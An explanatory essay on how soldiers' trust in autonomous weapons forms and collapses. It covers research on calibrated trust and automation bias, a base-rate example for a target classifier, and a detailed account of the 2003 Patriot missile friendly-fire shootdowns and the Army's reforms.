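# Why soldiers' trust in autonomous military systems can collapse in combat

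## Trust, reliability and the cost of a wrong shot

Autonomous military systems are machines that carry out part of a combat task, such as finding a target, steering a weapon or firing it, without a person directing each step. Armed forces already use many of them, including air and missile defences, guns that shoot down incoming rockets, cruise missiles, and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. People working with these systems often have seconds to act on a warning or ignore it. Acting on a false warning can kill a civilian or a comrade (fratricide, or friendly fire), while ignoring a true one can get the crew killed. Researchers have studied how people come to trust automated systems since the 1980s, and military psychologists now study how soldiers come to trust autonomous weapons.

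Confidence in autonomous systems "can quickly vanish" in combat, the anthropologist Roberto González writes in *The Pentagon Wants Human Soldiers to Trust Their Robot Comrades* (2024), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* adapted from his book *War Virtually*. He calls the engineering problems of robotic weapons "relatively straightforward" and the problem of getting people to trust them "bewilderingly complex". His evidence is mainly testimony. A Pentagon technical journal warned that troops would have no experience of anything like lethal autonomy, so developers would have to build trust almost from scratch. A data scientist at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton attributed the difficulty to psychology and wanted to reshape military culture to overcome it, a programme that González regards with some alarm. González does not measure how far or how fast confidence falls,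 so his claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

Many engineers expect trust to rise with performance. In *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*, Hendrickson (2019) predicted that trust would improve as artificial intelligence got better at handling complex surroundings. She borrowed a comparison from IBM, that people trust a cash machine to register a deposit, or a car to stop when they brake, because they have learned from experience that it will. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines trust in nearly the same terms, as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do set tasks.

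Some evidence supports the engineers' view. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier studies and found that the robot's own performance and attributes contributed most to trust. The surroundings contributed noticeably less. However, the average correlation between trust and the factors studied was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and participants in experiments do not face a soldier's risk of killing a friend.

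In the slide presentation *Warfighter Trust in Autonomy*, two US Marines, Malandra and Gillis, answer "Absolutely" to the question of whether a person can trust a machine, and cite GPS as an example. But their account of what trust means to a warfighter includes genuine concern for his interests, shared suffering, and a value of success that outweighs the consequence of failure. Better engineering cannot make a machine care or suffer, and the consequence of failure depends on the mission at least as much as on the machine.

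### What trust is

Most of this research uses Lee and See's definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people use automated systems. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

Reliance is what the person does, whether that is following the system, checking it, overriding it or switching it off. Lee and See link trust to reliance in a chain. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it but run out of time to engage it. Another may doubt the system but follow it anyway because he has four other jobs to do. So an observer who sees a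 crew ignore an alarm cannot conclude that the crew distrusts the machine.

Reliability is a property of the machine, measured by how often it performs correctly under stated conditions. If a system identifies 99% of tanks in a desert trial, that is little evidence of how well it would identify them in a snow-covered forest.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on its record (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). Trust with only one basis breaks more easily than trust with several. For example, a gunner who trusts a system only because it has never failed has no other reason to trust it once it fails. People also trust by category, because a machine belongs to an approved type or has behaved well in normal operation. Lee and See expect this kind of trust to collapse when conditions stop being normal, because that assurance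 no longer holds.

The experiments Lee and See review support part of González's claim. A machine's worst behaviour affects trust more than its average behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results does more damage than a large constant one, since operators can learn to work around a constant error. Trust appears to fall steeply below some level of reliability, but different studies have put that level at 90%, 70% and 60%. Lee and See conclude that no single figure exists, because trust also depends on when failures happen, what their consequences are and what people expected. Distrust can also persist because a person who has switched a system off no longer sees how well it works, which may be why trust fails to recover fully after engineers have improved the machine.

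Other results fit less well with the claim that trust can "quickly vanish". Trust drops most immediately after a fault, but the fault continues to affect it for some time, and trust recovers if the fault was temporary. Much of this evidence comes from simulations of ordinary work, such as running a pasteurisation plant. In that simulation, the worst outcome is a spoiled batch, and volunteers can watch the controller do better on the next one. A crew that has shot down its own side's pilots may not get a series of uneventful trials in which to regain trust.

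Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating performance trust, the belief that someone or something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. The pasteurisation plant could not reveal this distinction. A targeting system may reliably find and hit enemy vehicles but take no account of nearby civilians. A system that holds back more often would score worse on strikes, but a conscientious officer might still prefer it.

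### Calibrated trust and how it goes wrong

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. Overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to leave the navigation to an automated system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators undertrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of their benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Hendrickson, though optimistic, also wants personnel to keep some distrust.

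A single overall level of trust in a system is too coarse. An operator needs to be able to accept a radar's reading of an aircraft's speed while doubting the label "hostile" on the same screen, and to doubt that label more when jamming begins. Lee and See call this specificity, which covers both differences between functions and changes over time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study of military uses of AI, describes an experiment in which pilots received computer advice on de-icing. They did better than pilots without the aid when the advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. In another study, operators who redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight seemed to accept the computer's recommendations more readily as the level of automation rose. But Mayer writes that people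 tend to start out expecting a machine to work perfectly, and when it errs they overcorrect, going straight from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

Brittleness makes that swing more likely. A brittle system fails abruptly in situations its designers did not anticipate, and its earlier performance may give no warning. In 2023, Mayer gave the examples of image-recognition software that failed when the context changed and game-playing programs whose superhuman skill did not carry over to a similar game. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed a design trade-off in a briefing in which tuning a system for precise results in well-understood situations makes it more brittle elsewhere. The long clean record that persuades a crew to trust a machine may therefore come from the conditions its designers tuned it for.

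How much an error matters depends on who can stop it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without them. Supervision on the loop works only if operators have time to intervene. In one of the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the operators took no action in the short time they had to prevent the weapon from firing, according to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*. Soldiers do not always want the tighter form of control. Malandra and Gillis wanted supervision on the loop rather than having to approve each step towards a kill, although they would leave accountability with the warfighter.

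One remedy is to help people understand the system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understands a system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it outright, even if it is perfectly safe. But understanding does not always preserve trust. In Army-led research described in Space Daily's *When it comes to robots reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when it displayed its reasoning.

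*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out that calibration also requires measuring trust. The result must then be compared with a measurement of the machine, and the two may not be comparable. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a software testbed that tracked both during conversations with an AI system. The software classed every session as undertrust at the start, before the user had exchanged a word with the system. This happened because it estimated the system's trustworthiness from a wide range of performance and risk measures, but estimated the user's trust from a few signals of uncertain validity. The gap between the two estimates therefore did not reflect the user's judgement. An army that compared a questionnaire given to its troops with scores from a test range could mistakenly conclude, for the same reason, that the troops trusted the machine too little.

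### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Even a person who knows exactly how reliable a machine is can misread its alarms. Suppose an air-defence radar follows 10,000 tracks, each a moving object in the sky, and 100 of them are hostile. A classifier flags 99% of the hostile tracks and mistakenly flags 1% of the friendly ones.

| | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 99 | 99 | 198 |
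| Not flagged | 1 | 9,801 | 9,802 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 99 of the 100 enemies, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 friends, which is another 99. Half of its alarms are false, so a crew that fired at every alarm would kill as many friends as enemies.

This is consistent with the 99% accuracy figure, because the classifier labels 9,900 of the 10,000 tracks correctly. A device that called every track friendly would also label 9,900 correctly, so a system of this kind should not be judged by its accuracy alone. A crew needs to know the chance that a flagged track is hostile, which depends on the base rate, the proportion of all tracks that are hostile.

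The chance that an alarm is right depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. This classifier raises an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 99. With 100 hostile tracks among 10,000, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alarm and even after it. If 1,000 of the tracks were hostile, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and rise to 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If only 10 were hostile, the probability after an alarm would be about 9%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but a crew that learned to trust it during a large raid would overtrust it badly on a quiet day.

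### When to fire

Whether a one-half probability that a track is hostile justifies a shot depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, F the harm of shooting a friend, and M the harm of letting an enemy through, with correct decisions counted as zero harm.

If the crew fires, it hits a friend with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, an enemy gets through with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when

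(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M). The crew should therefore fire only if

p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy through, then F = 9M and the threshold is 9M/10M, or 0.9. If letting an enemy through is nine times as bad as shooting a friend, then M = 9F and the threshold is F/10F, or 0.1.

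Suppose two crews with the same mix of tracks on their screens both use the alarm that is right half the time. The first guards an airfield against small reconnaissance drones while many friendly aircraft fly overhead. It considers a wrong shot (F) nine times as bad as a missed enemy (M), so it should fire only if the alarm is right at least 90% of the time, and it should refuse to fire here. The second defends a crowded ship that a single missile could sink. It considers a missed enemy nine times as bad as a wrong shot, so it needs the alarm to be right only 10% of the time and should fire, even though half of such shots will hit friends. The crews should respond differently to the same alarm because their mistakes have different consequences. Wood reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that peacekeepers may distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular unit at war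 with an equal enemy would trust, because their missions differ.

At the same base rate, engineers could bring the first crew up to its threshold by cutting false alarms from 1% of friendly tracks to about 0.11%, so that the alarms included 11 friends and 99 enemies. A second source of evidence, such as identification friend or foe (IFF), could have the same effect. IFF is a radio system that queries an aircraft and treats a correct coded reply as a sign that it is friendly. If hostile aircraft were nine times as likely as friendly ones not to reply, a missing reply would raise the probability that the first crew's target was hostile from 0.5 to 0.9, provided that the classifier had not already used the missing reply.

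A human check, too, raises p only if the person has evidence of their own. An operator with a strong automation bias agrees with the machine whether or not it is right, so his agreement should not change anyone's estimate. Such a crew formally has a human in the loop, but p is no higher than it would be with the classifier alone.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula accounts for how bad a mistake is but not for who gets blamed, and blame in a real crew is not shared evenly. Lee and See report an experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was in fact the same controller. Trust in the partner influenced the decision to delegate more when the volunteers thought the partner was a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share final responsibility with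 a human partner but bear it alone with a machine. This blame could be included in F, but F would then differ from person to person, so the sergeant who presses the button and the admiral who may lose the ship would work out different thresholds for the same alarm.

Anticipated regret has a similar effect. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, made trust conditional on the use of autonomous weapons not resulting in "high-regret, unintended consequences". A high-regret outcome is an irreversible one that those responsible would dearly wish they had avoided, such as the death of a comrade or a civilian. If the second crew above follows the formula, it will regularly cause such outcomes even though each of its decisions was right. Few people could still believe they had decided rightly after the first death. An officer who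 foresees this may hold fire when the formula favours a shot, and his restraint would look to an observer like undertrust of the machine.

The formula also leaves out time. It offers two choices, but a crew with a minute to spare could also wait and gather evidence. Five seconds is too short for that, and the crew may not know p either. Mayer expects that people who must act quickly will often skip the machine's confidence estimate, even where the designers have provided one.

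Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection, to calibrated trust itself as well as the formula. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly advises him that the left path is shorter. He takes it, but the path has no shelter, and he slips in the rain and injures his head. His trust matched the quality of the tool's answer, but he needed to ask whether to go on at all. Benk and Sokol call a problem "small-world" when its possible states and outcomes are known and can be listed, and "large-world" when they are not. The theory of expected cost, from which the firing threshold comes, holds only for small worlds; the statistician Leonard Savage, one of its founders, thought it ridiculous to apply it elsewhere. Benk and Sokol still consider trust relevant and accept calibration for well-defined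 problems, but they object that researchers have made calibration the general goal.

The objection is sound up to a point, and the example of the two crews strengthens it. Both crews know that the alarm is right half the time, so both are perfectly calibrated, but that knowledge alone does not tell them what to do. Still, calibration seems necessary, though insufficient, in the parts of air defence that are close to a small world. There, a track is an aircraft or a missile and belongs to one side or another, and a crew that thinks its alarms are 99% certain when they are 50% certain will kill people whom a better-calibrated crew would spare.

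Air defence stops being a small world, where the probabilities are known, when the enemy tries to change them. The classifier's 1% false-alarm rate describes its performance under test conditions, and an opponent has every reason to create different ones. If jamming raised the rate to 5%, the classifier would flag 495 friends along with the 99 enemies, and the chance that an alarm is genuine would drop from one half to one in six. The alarm on the screen would look the same. Lee and See cite research in which people's trust responded differently to sabotage than to hardware or software faults, and they suggest that some systems should help operators tell the two apart. A crew can learn how often random faults occur, but an enemy who has found a deception that works can save it until the crew has come to rely on the machine.

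## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A US Air Force F-16 pilot also fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, but after the second shootdown the Air Force forbade them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Investigators blamed faulty equipment, loose software rules and poor training, not enemy deception.

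### Where the automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two soldiers watch symbols on a screen. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot crews' vigilance after 2003. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of operation. Semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, meaning the system fires unless someone stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they have few other ways to influence an engagement. Hawley considers this all-or-nothing design the main problem with Patriot.

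An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the early 1970s before giving it up under an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer did almost everything else. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first warheads of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The firing threshold was very low because a missed warhead would have done far more harm than a wasted shot.

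Patriot works at lower altitudes than Safeguard, the earlier missile defense system that supplied its automatic mode. Friendly aircraft fly at these altitudes, and tracks are harder to classify. The automatic mode applied fixed rules and handled ambiguous tracks poorly, leaving them to operators who might lack the time or skill to classify them. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army instructed crews not to use it when it fielded Patriot in January 1984. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might have helped in some Cold War battles.

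### What the Army learned from 1991

From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Iraq fired such missiles, called Scuds, at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scuds arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of the response, so crews switched to automatic mode. The results looked spectacular on television. According to Hawley, the Army's self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

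Much of Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles was illusory. The Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined video of 28 engagements and found no case in which Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional inquiry, found good evidence for four intercepts at most. The Army eventually reduced its claim to 24. Cirincione explained in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that most of the Patriot missiles exploded in the sky whether or not they had hit anything, so observers could mistake a miss for an intercept.

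In one clear failure during the war, Patriot did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces this to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

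Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been poor evidence that Patriot could recognise a friendly aircraft, and the better evidence available suggested that it had trouble doing so. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests earlier in the decade, and the problem came up again in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of those exercises, a Patriot unit would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real.

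*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's attempts to fit the system to its users, found that developers had not fully corrected Patriot's classification errors and that trainers had not taught operators about them. Instead, the Patriot community told crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. Training concentrated on ballistic missiles for the next 12 years, and officers lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

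In 1992, while working on another air-defence project, Hawley read the research on how people use automation and concluded that the Army should be cautious about the automatic mode. He argued this with the people who developed the system and its training but "got nowhere", so he set out the case in an unpublished paper and moved on to other work. Twelve years later, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley himself claims only that psychologists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system, not when or how often they will make them.

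### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, in the early hours of 23 March local time. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The most detailed public account of the shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

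A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They queried the track with identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. They fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

The Tornado was shot down only because several faults coincided. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, based on the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted the definition. The British board thought the definition should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, had passed a ground check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The most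 likely cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used.

The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed to the crew, because Patriot's software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew saw the hostile symbol and then noted the missing reply, they were partly counting the same fact twice. An independent check would have had to come from elsewhere, such as another radar or a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

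The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because the British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have seemed suicidal with only ten seconds to decide, but a crew that had a minute and had practised recognising false alarms might have held fire for part of it. This crew had trained on generic threats instead. The ministry described them as fully trained, although a British newspaper report in the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced.

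US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If that is right, the crew followed the rules and still shot down the Tornado. The British board made a similar point by listing the rules of engagement among the causes.

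### The F-16

A Patriot radar about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16 on 24 March (Los Angeles Times) or 25 March (CBS News). The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but injured nobody. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had apparently been preparing to fire. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

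Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, saw a white flash and assumed, like the soldiers around him, that Iraqi mortars had hit them. In fact, a friendly pilot had fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. Only days earlier, the Patriot force had shot down a friendly aircraft after mistaking it for a missile of that kind. Pilots and Patriot crews had reason to see each other as threats, because a pilot warned of a radar lock has little time to find out whose radar it is, and a crew that sees a missile approaching cannot assume that a friendly pilot fired it.

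### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

By then, crews in several places were seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist. Riggs described operators wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". The computers usually corrected these errors, but not always. Riggs once saw a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. According to *Machine Failing*, some of the false tracks arose when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, because their pulses could combine into the apparent path of a ballistic missile.

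On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and interference between neighbouring radars may have caused both reports, even if the second seemed to confirm the first.

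The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and had not fired only because their launchers were on standby. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired automatically.

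The PAC-3, the type of missile involved, destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own radar seeker in the last part of its flight. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to White's aircraft nearby. He doubts the crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Navy officials told White's father that two missiles had followed his son through his turns, and that it was probably over within four seconds.

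Commanders gave the standby order to reduce their reliance on a machine they no longer fully trusted. The order left the automatic logic running, with a single barrier to firing that a routine-sounding order could remove. Semi-automatic mode would have required an operator to approve the shot, although Hawley considers that mode inadequate against ballistic missiles. The commanders wanted to keep automatic mode's speed without its risk, but the control they chose did not work in the computer the way the director understood it.

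### Two out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Some accounts, including CBS News and *Machine Failing*, give 3 out of 12, or 25%, because they count the F-16 incident. The Patriot battery did not fire in that incident, so 18% is the better figure for how often Patriot units fired at the wrong target.

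Measured per sortie, the error rate was tiny. The Defense Science Board (2005), in a summary of its classified report on Patriot's performance, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days. The two shootdowns, which killed three friendly airmen, amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the classifier in the earlier example, which flags 99% of enemies and 1% of friends, would be right in only about 2% of its alarms. Patriot did far better than that.

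No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, so almost any aircraft in the sky had to be American or British, as Coyle said. The crews could not use this fact because their screens showed missiles, not aircraft. But it should have made them doubt the "anti-radiation missile" label. Those missiles usually come from aircraft, so Iraq was unlikely to be launching one.

### How trust collapsed

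Pilots quickly learned to fear Patriot. The military analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, says aircrews became noticeably more stressed whenever they flew within its range. When Patriot radars locked on to them, several pilots released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, and manoeuvred hard while they called controllers to get the battery to stop. In his last email home, White named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). Pilots already had some reason for this fear before the war, since Patriot radars often locked on to them in training.

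The decisive loss of trust was in the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units. After White's death, it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, so a battery needed specific permission for every shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". The crews launched no more missiles during the invasion. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

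The 2003 shootdowns are some of the best support for González's claim that confidence in autonomous systems can quickly vanish in combat. They happened less than two weeks apart, and the Air Force's restriction was far more severe than anything years of troubling exercises had produced. But trust did not vanish after the first deaths. Commanders kept automatic mode and added the standby rule, and only a second fratricide led to the ban. The ban is evidence that senior officers, who had to consider the safety of every pilot in the theatre, relied less on the system. Nobody seems to have measured the crews' trust, though Riggs's account suggests that some crew members already doubted their screens while still under orders based on the assumption that they would believe them.

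The ban also outlasted the emergency, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorize any Patriot shot. That fits Lee and See's observation that distrust can persist once people stop using a machine. But the ban might equally reflect a sound judgement that the underlying problems remained, and Hawley's findings give the Air Force reason to think so.

### Boredom and panic

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". He described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and worried about their "absolute trust in automation". His question led to the Patriot Vigilance project, in which Hawley and his colleagues read the investigation reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

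Their explanation starts with the change in the operator's job. Hawley defines supervisory control, also called being on the loop, as letting the machine do the work while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary. The job looks easier than manual control, but people do it badly. They find it hard to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and they lose track of a situation they are not actively managing. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is going on. During Vane's minute of panic, the crew was trying to work this out before the missile arrived.

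Patriot's designers left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then trained its crews for a simpler job. Investigators criticised its use of "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed procedures and received good marks for completing them. The crews thought they were ready for combat because they were good at these routines. Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in the same way as software, because they perform well only until they meet a situation they have not rehearsed. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and move them on before they became proficient.

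Hawley's diagnosis is persuasive, but it relies on two shootdowns, interviews and existing research, not on an experiment that compared well-trained crews with badly trained ones. It is also unclear whether more training would have solved the problem. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and that it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also doubts that simulators are a full answer, because the extreme situations in which skilled intervention matters most are the hardest to reproduce in training.

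For about 20 years, systems like Patriot had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Officials could therefore claim to meet it as long as a person was sitting at the console. Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a human gave the order that released the missile but did not know he was ordering a launch, so an investigator could learn little about who controlled the weapon from a record of who was in command.

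### Who was to blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement. It found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Central Command concluded that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although its public summary did not explain how. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. He argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

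Both views could be partly right. An operator could abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was probably some chance to save White. But the director first had to realise that his order had caused a launch, then doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and then act within seconds. A reprimand might make the next director more careful, but it would not change software that fires when a launcher becomes ready. It might also teach officers that hesitating is safer for their careers, which is dangerous when a real missile is coming. In a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, White's father, Dennis, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

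The Army board put only part of the blame on one officer, and also concluded that Patriot was too lethal a weapon to give to crews with such limited training. *Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote Patriot's software to a fixed specification and gave soldiers a proper chance to test it only when it was nearly finished and major changes were too expensive. Hawley recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests revealed the flaw, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

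This view competes with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack between them, some disasters are inevitable because nobody can foresee every combination of faults. Hawley applies the term to Patriot. *Machine Failing* accepts that it fits the F/A-18 shootdown, because interference between radars was hard to anticipate, but not the Tornado shootdown, because testers had repeatedly seen Patriot misidentify friendly aircraft. The distinction seems right, and it affects what an army should do. An army should repair the faults it knows about, and because there may be others, it has reason to keep some means of stopping the system.

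### What changed

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses, two of them largely engineering problems. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it often had in training, and the board was puzzled that the armed forces had never fixed it. Patriot also shared too little data with other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The third weakness was how crews operated the system. The Army had trained them to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, but they faced only occasional missiles among many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

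The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of any IFF failure. The Army said in 2004 that it was changing Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It later tested a larger command post, modelled on those of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should decide whether to fire. It also increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change is accepting that the system can be wrong.

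Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new software and the new command post in 2006. Hawley's team had warned that crews were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. Evaluators concluded that the Army's training did not prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system, but Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to approve the software and leave the problems for later. This was partly because the Army required a programme manager to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault before release, but required no such plan for faults in training.

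In 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that crews still changed jobs too soon, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when something unscripted happened. The Army had done more to warn crews that Patriot could be wrong than to improve their ability to act on that warning. A soldier who knows that the computer is sometimes wrong, but cannot tell when, has little choice but to accept every alarm or distrust them all.

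### The price of distrust

Hawley does not conclude that the Army should abandon the automatic mode. In a saturation attack, an enemy fires so many missiles at once that people who approve each shot cannot keep up. Crews who trusted the system too little to use its automatic mode would then let missiles through. He regards such distrust as the opposite of the error made in 2003, and notes that the automatic mode was built for such attacks.

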